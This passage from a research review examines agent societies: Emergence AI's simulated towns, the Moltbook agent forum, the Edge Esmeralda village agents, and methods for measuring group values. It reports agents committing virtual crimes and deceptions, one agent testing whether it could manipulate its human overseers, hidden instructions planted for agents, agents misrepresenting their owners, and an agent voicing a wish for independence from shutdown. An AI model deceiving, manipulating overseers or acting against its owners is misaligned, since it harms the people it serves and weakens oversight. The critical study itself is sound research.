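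Time mattered less for crime than some coverage suggests. In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, Anchor punched back within the same minute, and thefts and threats followed in the next 90 minutes. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026) relays the researchers' view that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The deceptions in the Claude town fit that explanation better. The first ones the researchers' classifier flagged came on the tenth day, so a week-long test would have missed them.

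### The Claude agents in the mixed town

Emergence AI claims that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. The company calls this normative drift and concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

The mixed town had two Claude agents, Lovely and Kade. Lovely committed no crimes, published a statistical study of aggression in the town, and built a brick monument to the residents who had died. The claim therefore rests on one episode involving Kade.

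Flora, an agent running on Gemini, had been setting fire to buildings since the fourth day. By the tenth day, it had burned Kade's home and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora, beginning "You burned my home twice", and stole credits from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions.

Kade's thefts are a real change in behaviour, because the Kade in the Claude town had the same role and committed no violations in 1,826 actions. But they are poor evidence that a norm had spread. If Kade had learned from its neighbours that theft was acceptable, it should also have stolen from residents who had not harmed it, but it took credits only from the arsonist and stopped after two thefts. A spreading norm should also reach agents that only witness the conduct, and Lovely lived in the same town without taking it up.

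Kade may even have been defending a norm. The town had laws against arson but no police to enforce them, and taking an arsonist's credits is a crude fine. On this reading, Kade behaved differently in the mixed town because there was an offender to punish, which there never was in the Claude town.

Several other explanations are possible:

- **Self-defence.** Agents recharge at home, and a fire keeps everyone out of a building for four hours. Flora's fires could therefore threaten Kade's survival, and taking its credits might weaken it.
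- **Scarcity.** A theft can bring in as many as ten credits, more than three times what an agent starts with. Kade may have needed them.
- **Role.** Kade's prompt told it to take risks that other agents avoid. This can't be the whole cause, since the same prompt led to no crime in the Claude town, but it may have made retaliation more likely once there was a provocation.
- **Role-play.** A model that has read many stories may continue this one in the usual way, with revenge. The prompt also kept the grievance in view, because it listed Kade's tensions with other residents at every turn.

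Researchers could test these explanations separately by restarting the mixed town many times from a saved copy of the ninth day. In one version, Flora would burn only other residents' homes, so that Kade saw the crimes without suffering from them. In another, Kade's home would burn down by accident. In a third, Kade would have plenty of credits. Researchers could also move Kade, with its memories, to the Claude town. Stealing from peaceful neighbours there would be much stronger evidence that Kade had learned a new way of behaving.

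### A larger change in the other direction

The agents running on Grok changed their behaviour most, becoming more peaceful, though Kade's thefts drew more attention. The table shows violations as a percentage of all actions.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

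Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding population restrained the Grok agents, but they also describe the same population as a "high-violation majority" to which the Claude agents were exposed. The first description is more accurate, since two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91 per cent of the violations.

The restraint may not have come from a norm either. In the Grok town, a punch usually met with another punch, so one quarrel produced many crimes. An agent just as ready to throw the first punch would commit fewer crimes among neighbours that did not hit back. The Grok agents' roles also differed between the towns. They filled all ten roles in their own town but only three in the mixed one, and none of them was the conflict mediator there. Even agents on the same model can differ considerably. Among the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, violations made up 7.8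 per cent of Flora's actions, 3.1 per cent of Mira's and 0.6 per cent of Anchor's.

The crime counts also conflict. The company's first report gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent, from which the percentages come, adds up to 237. Different definitions do not explain the gap, because the breakdown is supposed to cover the same three crimes and also includes Kade's threat, which is not one of them. The paper also attributes 56 fires to Flora in one place and 28 in another. If Grok agents committed all 115 missing crimes, their rate in the mixed town would be 5.5 per cent and the improvement would disappear. That is unlikely, but the comparison is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion until the researchers reconcile the figures.

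The logs may contain better evidence that conduct spreads. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil says that an agent that is hugged tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes cascade the same way. The article gives no figures. Hugs passed on to a third agent would be more convincing than Kade's case, because they can't be retaliation. A researcher would still need to rule out simpler causes, such as a party where everyone hugs.

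The mixed town's crime count rose steeply and then levelled off. According to the company's first report, it levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. The deaths could explain the change, because a town of three has fewer possible criminals and victims. Akkil and colleagues also mention the possibility that the residents had developed some restraint.

### How far the results reach

Although Emergence AI ran each configuration several times, it published detailed figures for only one run of each. It says the numbers varied between runs but doesn't say by how much. Readers can be fairly confident that Claude towns were peaceful and Grok towns collapsed, but they can't tell whether the mixed town usually ended with three survivors, or whether a Claude agent stole anything in the other runs. The company also concludes that agent societies either coordinate or collapse, with little in between,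 but five towns are limited evidence for such a general claim.

Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini are their developers' cheaper and faster models, whereas Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, above Haiku. The Grok agents also ran on a version that does not reason before it answers. Some apparent differences in values may therefore be differences in ability, especially where agents died because they failed to look after themselves. Akkil and colleagues say they are not ranking models. Press coverage was less careful. Euronews (2026), for instance, presented the outcomes "model by model" and described Claude's as the strongest.

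Emergence AI's report on the towns ends by arguing that future AI systems need formally verified safety architectures. The company did not test any such architecture in the towns, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells businesses what it calls verified autonomy (see, for example, its *Building verified autonomy for mission-critical enterprise systems*). It has published its prompts, so outsiders can see that they listed violence as a source of influence.

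A "crime" in these towns is a call to a tool that the designers supplied, and it harms nobody outside the software. The simulation nevertheless has an entry in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), with an AI-written summary. Whether agents would treat real property the same way depends partly on whether they took the town seriously. The prompt told them that they lived in "Emergence World, an agent civilization" with many secrets to uncover, which sounds like a game. One agent, Mira, tested whether its billboard posts could manipulate the humans running the simulation, so it had apparently realised that people were watching. Researchers can test whether models recognise an experiment, but a model that does may still behave as it would elsewhere.

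AI Village, run by the non-profit AI Digest, offers a comparison, though not a controlled one. Its 15 agents work on shared projects with their own computers and access to the real world, and by June 2026 it had been running for 435 days. Its co-founder Adam Binksmith told Shaastra that it is more like an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study than a laboratory experiment. He and his colleagues have seen mostly cooperation, along with some frustration and deception. When a GPT agent struggled with a video game that the group had built, a DeepSeek agent made itself taskmaster and demanded progress reports every 30 seconds, although nobody had given the agents a tool for bullying.

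On its *Emergence World* project page, Emergence AI has announced a second season with stronger models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and a reasoning version of Grok 4.2. The results do not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The Grok town will be the most informative, because agents that remember to recharge would live long enough to show whether their feuds die down or the residents agree on a law to stop them.

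## How reward, imitation and policing shape talk on an agent social network

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents that Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026. Anyone can enter their own agent, whereas designers chose the residents of the simulated towns and the tools they could use. The site works much like Reddit. Agents write posts, comment on them and vote them up or down in topic communities called submolts, while people are officially limited to watching. Researchers have looked there for norms that develop outside the laboratory, because agents can receive upvotes, copy one another and object to one another's behaviour.

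Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026 and bring its team into Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The site is still running. In June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents and described about 207,000 of them as human-verified. Many registered agents never post. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents in a dataset of over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

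### How an agent comes to post

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an assistant running on its owner's computer. The Associated Press (2026) reports that OpenClaw can access the owner's files and messaging apps, and that owners direct their agents to join the forum. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), a set of text files specifies each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some owners probably leave much more open than others. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prints the rules for several experimental agents. The rules for one agent, Maverick, include "Take initiative; better to engage than stay silent." Another agent must keep no memory between sessions.

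Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, traced how OpenClaw uses these files. A timer starts a session every 30 minutes to four hours. The software builds a prompt from general instructions, tool descriptions, the agent's identity and memory files, a record of its activity on Moltbook, and a page of directions downloaded from the site each time. The page included instructions to "upvote generously" and to put engagement ahead of writing new posts. The agent reads part of the feed, then comments, votes or posts. When the session ends, the software discards what the agent has read unless the agent wrote a note in its memory files.

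For one representative agent, Corvus, the fixed part of the prompt was about 25,300 tokens (words or pieces of words). A typical 200-token post would make up less than 0.8 per cent of the model's input.

### What the agents talked about

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied Moltbook's first 3.5 days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Posts that drew a comment typically got the first one within 24 seconds, but 93.5 per cent of comments never received a reply. When one agent had replied to another, the other had ever replied to it in only about 20 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to 70 per cent on some human networks. Exact duplicates made up 34.1 per cent of all messages.

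De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that activity and popularity on Moltbook follow many of the same statistical patterns as in human online communities. For example, a few agents account for much of the activity. Holtz cautions that such patterns also arise in networks that aren't social, and he gives more weight to the lack of back-and-forth between agents.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, collected 122,438 posts from roughly the first week and sorted 106,136 English ones into six themes.

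| Theme | Share of posts | Posts in the theme with a positive tone |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and identity | 30.9% | 13.8% |
| Building and repairing software | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| Crypto tokens and trading | 18.0% | 19.2% |
| Greetings and community rituals | 15.7% | 56.2% |
| Security threats | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Helping humans | 5.4% | 52.8% |

Models in unguided conversations often turn to the subject of consciousness too, but Moltbook agents also have prompts that suggest it. One agent wrote, "Every morning I wake up with no memories and check my own diary". This is close to a paraphrase of a line in the identity file that Dube and colleagues inspected, "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory".

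Estimates of how much agents talk about themselves vary with the method. Holtz found identity-related language in 68.1 per cent of unique messages, but his examples include the word "memory", which an agent might also use when reporting a storage fault. Dube and colleagues classified whole topics instead and found that 21.3 per cent of posts were on topics about the agents themselves. Holtz also found that agents used the phrase "my human", meaning their owner, about 94 times per 1,000 messages.

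### Whether upvotes change what agents write

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,335 agents for the site's first month and reports that they respond strongly to social rewards. For each agent that had received upvotes, the researchers calculated what share of its posts came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60 per cent for the agents with the most karma (a running total of approval) and about 35 per cent for those in the middle of the ranking, who had a karma of 5.

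Much of this pattern would appear even if agents ignored upvotes. If an agent's best post is equally likely to be any of its $n$ posts, the average share that comes after it is

$$\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

This is 33 per cent for an agent with three posts and 45 per cent for one with ten, and it approaches 50 per cent as the number of posts grows. Agents with more karma have probably posted more, so the share should rise with karma anyway. Only the part above 50 per cent needs another explanation, and changes in how much attention the site attracts could explain it. If an agent posts 20 times at a steady pace and its fifth post does best because the site was attracting a lot of attention that week, its share is 75 per cent, even though the upvotes did not change how it posted.

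Feng and colleagues compared what agents wrote with the personas on their profiles. Among 9,214 agents, the average similarity between posts and persona was 0.345 before the most upvoted post and 0.256 after it, and similarity fell for 71 per cent of agents. They suggest that rewards cause agents to drift from their identities. But they also found, in an analysis that did not consider upvotes, that similarity declines over an agent's first week, so comparing posts before and after almost any date might show some drop.

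A token craze could have produced much of the rest. In a scheme called mbc-20, agents traded in a new token by publishing short pieces of code as posts, which made up 96 per cent of all posts on 9 February. Unless the researchers excluded these posts from this comparison, an agent that wrote a popular introduction in January and joined the craze in February would look as if upvotes had changed its personality.

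Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, ran a better test. They took a run of an agent's posts, ten for example, and picked out the 30 per cent with the highest scores and the 30 per cent with the lowest. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the successful ones:

$$NP = (d'_{\text{low}} - d_{\text{low}}) - (d'_{\text{high}} - d_{\text{high}})$$

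Here $d_{\text{high}}$ is the distance between the average of the current ten posts and the average of the high-scoring posts, and $d_{\text{low}}$ is the same for the low-scoring posts. A prime, as in $d'$, means the distance is measured from the next ten posts instead. Suppose both distances start at 0.30, and the next ten posts are 0.25 from the high-scoring posts and 0.32 from the low-scoring ones. The net progress, $NP$, is then $0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07$. A positive number means the agent has moved towards what others liked.

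The researchers repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled among the posts, to see what the results would look like if votes had no effect. The real and shuffled results were almost the same, and both centred on zero. The most active agents changed least over time, and those that did change moved in no common direction.

The two studies partly measure different things. An agent could post more after a success, or stray from its persona, without moving towards the posts that others upvoted. Li, Li and Zhou have the stronger evidence on whether upvotes steer content, because they compared their results with shuffled scores. But their test needs two full runs of posts from each agent, so it provides little evidence about occasional posters. The average agent in Feng and colleagues' data posted seven times.

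Upvotes are unlikely to have a large effect, because they can change later posts only if the score reaches the agent's prompt or memory, or if the owner notices it and edits the agent's files. Moltbook also told agents to upvote generously, which makes an upvote a weak sign of approval.

### Whether agents copy one another

In Holtz's data, seven messages, repeated word for word, made up 16.1 per cent of everything posted. Several promoted crypto tokens or other ways to make money. Near-copies were rare, and only 0.2 per cent of sampled pairs of distinct messages had a word overlap above one half. People usually adapt the phrases they pick up from each other, so this pattern looks more like scripts posting fixed text than a community developing a custom.

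To look for norms within communities, Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts in each of 189 submolts and had a model assess the ten most typical posts in each group. The model identified a clear norm in 406 of 861 groups, and 130 submolts had at least one such group. This shows that many communities have recognisable formats, but not that their members learned them from each other. Posts on a trading forum, for example, would often mention prices even if no member imitated another. In the same data, 85.6 per cent of agents took part in only one submolt, so the differences between communities may come largely from who joined them. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by following agents that move from one submolt to another.

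Li, Li and Zhou tested influence more directly. They compared up to 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with up to 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the post the agent had commented on than the earlier ones were, and the same test with randomly chosen posts from the same day gave much the same result. Across the whole site, the average content of posts soon stabilised, but individual posts remained about as varied as before. Each post's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours rose for about three days and then stayed level.

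Feng and colleagues conclude that agents "converge on community-specific norms", while Li, Li and Zhou find no convergence. The findings are compatible because Feng and colleagues describe formats that recur within a submolt, whereas Li, Li and Zhou test whether agents become more alike over time. Posts in a submolt can share a format from its first day without the agents who join changing how they write.

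Agents may still influence each other briefly. When a post was hostile, 13.7 per cent of the comments under it were hostile too, compared with 3.6 per cent under other posts. Some subjects probably provoke hostility whatever the first post is like, but agents may also be responding to the post itself, which is in their prompt while they write a reply and is usually gone by the next session. Dube and colleagues call this contextual conditioning and argue that researchers have mistaken it for social learning.

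Moltbook differs from the naming game, perhaps because its agents keep little record of each other, whereas conventions in the naming game built up in the agents' memories. Moltbook posts remain on the site, however, so a pattern could still spread if enough agents read and reuse them.

### Who corrects whom

The token craze also produced the clearest complaints about other agents' conduct. Posts containing the code appeared in 47 of 160 submolts unrelated to crypto. Across those 160 submolts, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the craze in ordinary language. Of these, 305 were complaints, including one that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Agents also complained in 30 submolts where the code posts were discussed but had not appeared.

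The researchers describe this as norm enforcement, which seems too strong. There were about 597,000 code posts, or nearly 2,000 for every complaint. The complaints were separate posts, and a script can trade tokens without reading them. Feng and colleagues did not measure whether any offender stopped. The offenders apparently faced no penalty, so the complaints may not maintain a norm in Anagnou and Salge's sense.

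Agents also warn each other about risky instructions. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that Manik and Wang studied 39,026 posts and found that about 18 per cent contained language urging others to act, while toxic replies were rare. Feng and colleagues add that these posts were significantly more likely than others to draw replies cautioning against unsafe behaviour. The 18 per cent presumably includes harmless posts too, such as suggestions to install a useful tool.

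*Form Without Function* presents these results as a sign that agent communities regulate themselves. But developers train models to warn users about unsafe steps, and an agent could bring that habit to Moltbook without learning it from its peers. A researcher could test this by showing the same posts to agents that have never used the site. If those agents gave as many warnings, explaining the warnings would not require a community norm. The warnings would still be useful to an agent that read them before following the instructions.

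### How much is the owners' doing

Some of the apparent agreement among agents may come from a small number of people. The security company Wiz found exposed data in which 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of roughly 88 each. In Dube and colleagues' data, the most active 1 per cent of agents produced 76 per cent of all posts and comments. They cite Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*, which found that four accounts had written 32 per cent of all comments. Li used the timing of posts to separate human influence from agents' own activity and concluded that people had started many of the viral episodes.

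People can also use the site directly. *When Agents Talk* reports that some got around the checks meant to keep humans out, then ran large spam campaigns and planted hidden instructions for agents. A threatening post may therefore be an agent's own output, an owner's instruction or a person's joke, and readers often can't tell which from the text alone.

Dube and colleagues argue that the agents' software and files explain most of the talk. They report that a post takes up only 0.8 per cent of the prompt, but this is weak evidence because a ten-word question at the end of a long prompt can determine the whole answer. Better support comes from the comments, which were only loosely related to the posts they answered, with an average similarity of 0.23, where 1 would mean the same direction of meaning. The researchers also worked backwards from patterns in the talk to features of the software.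 Deploying agents that differ only in their identity files would show more directly how much the files matter.

### Hostility and risk to people

*Form Without Function* also describes a risk report by Riegler and Gautam, which covered 19,802 posts and gave Moltbook a "critical" rating. The report found coordinated bots, attempts to manipulate other agents, and widespread hostility to humans. "Widespread" does not show how many posts were hostile, and other evidence suggests that openly hostile language was uncommon. Li, Ma and colleagues classified 9.9 per cent of posts as negative in tone and only 1.6 per cent as angry. Most posts about helping humans were positive.

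Tone is a poor guide to values, though. One agent wrote, "I want to be the first agent to pay my own server bills". The statement is not hostile, but an agent that acted on it would be harder for its owner to switch off. The agent gave up nothing by writing it, so the statement is weak evidence that the agent values independence.

Measurements of tone also vary a lot. Dube and colleagues report that fear accounted for 40.3 per cent of posts that expressed any emotion, while the share calculated from Li, Ma and colleagues' figures is about 9 per cent. Both teams used the same type of classifier, but on different collections of posts.

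The more immediate risk comes from what the agents can do outside Moltbook. An OpenClaw agent can open its owner's files, so a post with hidden instructions could harm the owner even if most agents on the network were friendly.

### Agents whose owners live together

Edge Esmeralda is a month-long temporary village in Healdsburg, California, where people live and work together. In June 2026, its organisers offered participants personal agents to find out whether these could help a real community deliberate and govern itself better, according to their announcement (Edge Esmeralda, 2026). The main account of the results is *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, by Cosmos Institute, one of the groups that ran the experiment.

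At first, people mostly asked the 239 agents practical questions, such as where dinner was. The agents also negotiated with each other over whether their owners should meet. The system found 9,688 possible connections and suggested 572 of them to people. In 147 cases, both sides accepted and began to chat.

One resident built a forum similar to Moltbook, and the agents used it to write 469 posts and work on a "living constitution". These agents were supposed to represent real people, whereas those in the experiments on written charters played invented characters. The organisers do not report that the agents adopted the constitution or enforced any part of it.

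Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes two incidents on the forum. On 13 June, two apparent agents in the same discussion turned out to be posting from one account. On 18 June, an agent called PoolParty proposed packaging the forum's discussions to earn money. Other agents objected that this would turn the community's conversations into a commercial product, and at least one said it would not do this for profit. PoolParty kept arguing for several rounds. This exchange is closer to policing than the complaints about mbc-20, because the objectors confronted the agent directly and it responded. But it is a single case, and it is unclear whether the objections changed what PoolParty did.

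Some agents misrepresented their owners by making up personal details or attributing invented ideas to them. In a separate project, residents created 82 AI personas to help divide a $10,000 community fund among proposals such as a sauna and 3D printer filament. One owner said their persona "did vote pretty much how I would have", but the owners did not confirm the final allocation before the system recorded it.

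Agents that served their own users could also cause problems for the village. Together they used up the shared credits that paid for the language models, and residents already had more promising people to meet than time to meet them. Cosmos Institute concludes that aligning individual agents does not automatically align the group. For example, each extra search benefited one person, but everyone shared the cost. A spending limit for each agent might have prevented the credit shortage without changing the agents' values.

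## How group values are measured, and where the measurements fail

Researchers have judged groups of agents by how the agents describe themselves, which values their messages appeal to, what they choose, and what happens to the group. These measurements often disagree. The agents at Edge Esmeralda used up a shared budget while each served its own user. Asking them about their values would probably not have predicted this, because the shortage came from the combined effect of many reasonable searches.

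### What each instrument measures

| Instrument | What goes in | What comes out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Statements or portraits for the agent to rate | A score for each value | Whether the agent acts on its answers |
| Labels on messages | Text the agent wrote to others | The values the text appeals to | Priorities the agent acts on but never mentions |
| Staged conflict | A dilemma in which two values favour different options | How often the agent chooses each value | What the agent does when its choice has a cost |
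| Group outcomes | The log of a whole run | Survival, wealth, crimes or rules | Which agents and values caused the outcome |

Questionnaires are easy to run but unreliable. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), models tend to give answers that make a good impression (social desirability bias). *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) reports that rewording the prompt or changing the answer format can shift the measured values a lot, even when the meaning stays the same. The measured values also correlated only weakly with the actions a model preferred.

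In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared a questionnaire with staged choices. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 47 Americans rated how much they resembled the people described in short portraits. They then answered questions based on Reddit posts asking for advice. Each question offered four courses of action, each expressing a different one of Schwartz's ten values.

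Answers to the questionnaire correlated with choices at an average of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, so people also show a gap between the values they profess and the ones they choose. These figures are rough because each correlation rests on only ten values. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

Rewording the prompts changed the choices much less than it changed the questionnaire scores, but stable choices are not necessarily a good measure of values. The ten models' choices produced almost identical profiles, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, and the average person's profile matched them almost as closely. This may be because some values are hard to turn into good advice. If the power-seeking option is usually a bad idea, nearly everyone will avoid it, whatever they value. The models were also advising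 strangers, so they gave up nothing by recommending generosity.

Labelling the values expressed in agents' messages avoids the artificial setting of a questionnaire. Ye, Xie and colleagues developed one such method, Generative Psychometrics for Values, in which a language model infers values from ordinary text. The label needs to record whether the writer supports a value, because people also write about values they reject. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), a model judge therefore gives each text two scores per value, one for how similar it is to what a strong believer in the value would write and one for the attitude it expresses towards the value. An agent that condemns a neighbour's greed is writing about power, but its message should get a negative attitude score for power.

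### An agent that professes benevolence and withholds help

Suppose a resident of a town like CIVA has 8 units of cash, and staying alive costs one unit a day. A neighbour who has half a unit and will starve tomorrow asks the resident for one unit.

| Instrument | What the researcher finds | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The resident gives helping others 6 out of 6 | Very benevolent |
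| Labels on messages | It writes, "We look after each other here. Stay strong!" | Very benevolent |
| Staged conflict | It recommends sharing in 8 of 10 written dilemmas | Mostly benevolent |
| Log of actions | It gives the neighbour nothing | Not benevolent |
| Group outcome | Another resident gives one unit, and nobody dies | A benevolent town |

The neighbour's survival depends only on what the residents do. The group outcome hides this resident's refusal to help because someone else helped. If all 25 residents answered and acted as this one did, their average questionnaire score would still be 6, but the neighbour would die because nobody helped.

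CIVA's logs allow this kind of comparison because they record residents' assessments, messages and decisions separately. Counting kind actions can also mislead. In one log that Zhang and colleagues published as an example of benevolence, two residents agreed to exchange gifts to strengthen their bond. If the gifts were equal, a count would include two generous acts even though neither resident ended up richer.

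A single refusal does not show that the resident lacks benevolence. It may have been saving for its own survival, or it may have failed to use the gift command correctly. It is less likely to have misjudged which option was kind, since four models chose correctly about 83.5 per cent of the time when Huang and colleagues told them to pick the benevolent action.

A better test would restart the town from the same moment many times and vary whether the resident has 2, 8, 20 or 100 units. A resident that begins to share at 20 units has some benevolence but puts its own security first. If it keeps everything even with 100 units, its kind words are probably just a style of speech.

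### Choices that depend on the partner

An agent may also treat a rival differently from a friend. *CoopValue* (Tang and Yeh, 2026) presents 1,778 scenarios in which agents cooperate and two of Schwartz's ten values conflict. The scenarios cover every pair of values and three kinds of cooperation: reciprocal, where each side expects something back; altruistic, where one side helps without a return; and "coopetitive", where the partners also compete. Tang and Yeh tested 24 models from eight families to see how the models' preferences varied with the kind of cooperation. They conclude that researchers should assess values in interactive settings.

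A value profile measured in one kind of relationship may be a poor guide to an agent's values in another. An agent could favour benevolence with an ally and achievement with a competitor, so a group of such agents could become less generous because its members began competing for the same contract. A test that doesn't specify the relationship would give an average that might fit neither situation.

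The scenarios are more informative about single values than about particular pairs. Ten values form 45 pairs, so an even spread over three kinds of cooperation would leave about 13 scenarios for each pair and kind of cooperation. A model choosing at random would pick one of the two values in at least 9 of 13 scenarios about 27 per cent of the time. Each value appears in nine pairs, so it would have about 119 scenarios per kind of cooperation.

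Even many pairwise choices may not produce a consistent ranking of values. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) reports that nearly all the models tested made circular choices. For example, an agent might choose security over achievement, achievement over tradition, and tradition over security. No value profile can describe such an agent, and the values that seem to guide a group of such agents will depend on which conflicts come up.

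Many staged value conflicts also rule out responses that matter in a group. The prompt in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* requires models to choose immediately, without compromise. This produces clear data, but agents in a real group could negotiate, wait or ask for more information. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) is closer to real conditions because it places conflicts between two values in working software environments, where the agent has to act.

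### Models as judges

Groups of agents produce far more text than people can read, so researchers often use a model judge to label it. To check a judge, they compare its labels with human ones, usually with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each rater says "yes" half the time, they will agree on half the cases by chance. Agreement on 75 per cent of cases then gives a kappa of 0.5.

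Model judges agree with humans more on clear questions than on matters of interpretation. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of published social simulations, used models for both. Three models voting on whether a paper was eligible for the audit had a kappa of 0.91 with human reviewers. The kappas of six models judging whether a study's prompts steered agents towards a particular result ranged from 0.24 to 0.61. These models often flagged assigned personality traits as steering, but the human reviewers considered them a legitimate way to make agents differ.

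Identifying the value expressed in a text requires interpretation. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, gave models 1,000 short Russian texts that human annotators had labelled with one of Schwartz's ten values. They report an accuracy of 0.683 for the first guess and 0.892 when any of the top three guesses counted. About half of the errors confused neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, twice as many as expected by chance. Many of these errors would matter little to a researcher studying only the broader groups of values. Confusing power with security could matter more, because they are neighbours from different groups, and in CIVA rejecting security made the population collapse, while pursuing power kept it low.

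Even a fairly accurate judge can distort measurements of rare behaviour. Suppose 5 per cent of messages in one town are deceptive and 1 per cent in another, and the judge catches 80 per cent of deceptive messages but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. It will flag 8.75 per cent of messages in the first town and 5.75 per cent in the second. The first town has five times as much deception but appears to have only about one and a half times as much, and most of the flagged messages in both towns are honest.

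A judge may also share the blind spots of the agents it labels. *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations* (2026) tested whether one copy of a model could name a value that another copy described in the context of a relationship. The relationships were communal sharing, equal exchange, authority and market trade. Recognition was high for Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral models, but it was weakest for self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, especially in communal sharing. A judge could therefore miss self-interest in a group that describes itself as a community.

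High recognition between copies of a model doesn't show that people would read the text the same way, because both copies share any odd idea the model has of benevolence. Using a judge model from another company helps, but models from different companies can also agree with each other more than with people.

Changing the judge can greatly change the result. In the PIMMUR audit, GPT-5.6 Terra rated the prompts of 28 per cent of studies as acceptably neutral, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rated 73 per cent that way. Comparisons between groups can depend less on the choice of judge than absolute levels do. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), two judges labelled the values in morals that people and models had drawn from stories. Gemini found values much more often than the other judge, but both found more in the models' morals than in the human ones.

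The scale also affects the results. In Atif and colleagues' study, the share of agents found faithful to their profiles depended on whether a balanced position counted as faithful. Researchers should therefore report results for more than one judge and threshold. They should also have people label a sample from every group they compare, because a judge that is accurate on average could still be more lenient towards one model's agents.

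### What a claim of emergence needs

Even a correct measurement of a group's values does not show that they emerged from interaction. The agents might have reached the same position alone, or the prompt might have led them to it. Researchers need control conditions to separate these causes. Suppose 40 per cent of agents support a proposed rule at first, and researchers run four versions of a ten-round experiment.

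| What the agents receive | Support after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Only their own earlier notes | 50% |
| The same, plus a statement that others are present but silent | 52% |
| Messages taken from another group's discussion | 64% |
| Messages from their own group, which can respond to them | 80% |

In this example, further reflection adds 10 points, the presence of others adds 2, reading arguments adds 12, and a real exchange adds 16. A researcher who compared only the first and final opinions would attribute all 40 points to the group. Fadel and colleagues' solo version and the shuffled scores in the Moltbook study by Li, Li and Zhou were controls of this kind.

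Another approach is to change one agent and watch the others. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) disturb the values in a system of agents and measure how far the change spreads, using 56 values from one of Schwartz's surveys. If the other agents do not respond, influence between members is unlikely to explain the group's position.

Researchers also need several runs. If a simulated town collapses in 30 per cent of runs, a single run has a 70 per cent chance of missing the problem. Five runs would still miss it 17 per cent of the time, and ten about 3 per cent. Repeated runs don't show whether the result depends on the wording, so researchers should also vary the prompts, names and order of options.

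*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that an exploratory study needs less robustness checking than one that claims to have found a mechanism, and that advice to policymakers needs the most. In its example of a simulated echo chamber, many agents join different clusters from one run to the next. The finding that clusters form might survive a robustness check, but a claim about which agents join which cluster would not.

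### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* examined whether published simulations take such precautions. It assessed 576 studies, from 350 papers dated December 2022 to May 2026, on six criteria whose initials form the name. The table gives the share of studies that passed, excluding those that did not report enough to judge.

| Criterion | A study passes if | All studies | Compliance with existing norms | Emergence of norms and institutions | Open-ended societies |
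|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have traits, roles or backgrounds | 85.4% | 90.9% | 76.0% | 100% |
| Interaction | One agent's output affects another agent | 92.6% | 75.0% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Memory | Agents retain information over repeated rounds | 83.5% | 55.6% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Minimal control | Prompts do not steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 37.5% |
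| Unawareness | At least four of six models fail to identify the experiment | 37.7% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 87.5% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with human data | 36.1% | 8.3% | 24.0% | 0% |

Overall, 91.1 per cent of studies failed at least one criterion, and 14 studies (2.4 per cent) met all six. The rest had no recorded failure but left out some necessary information.

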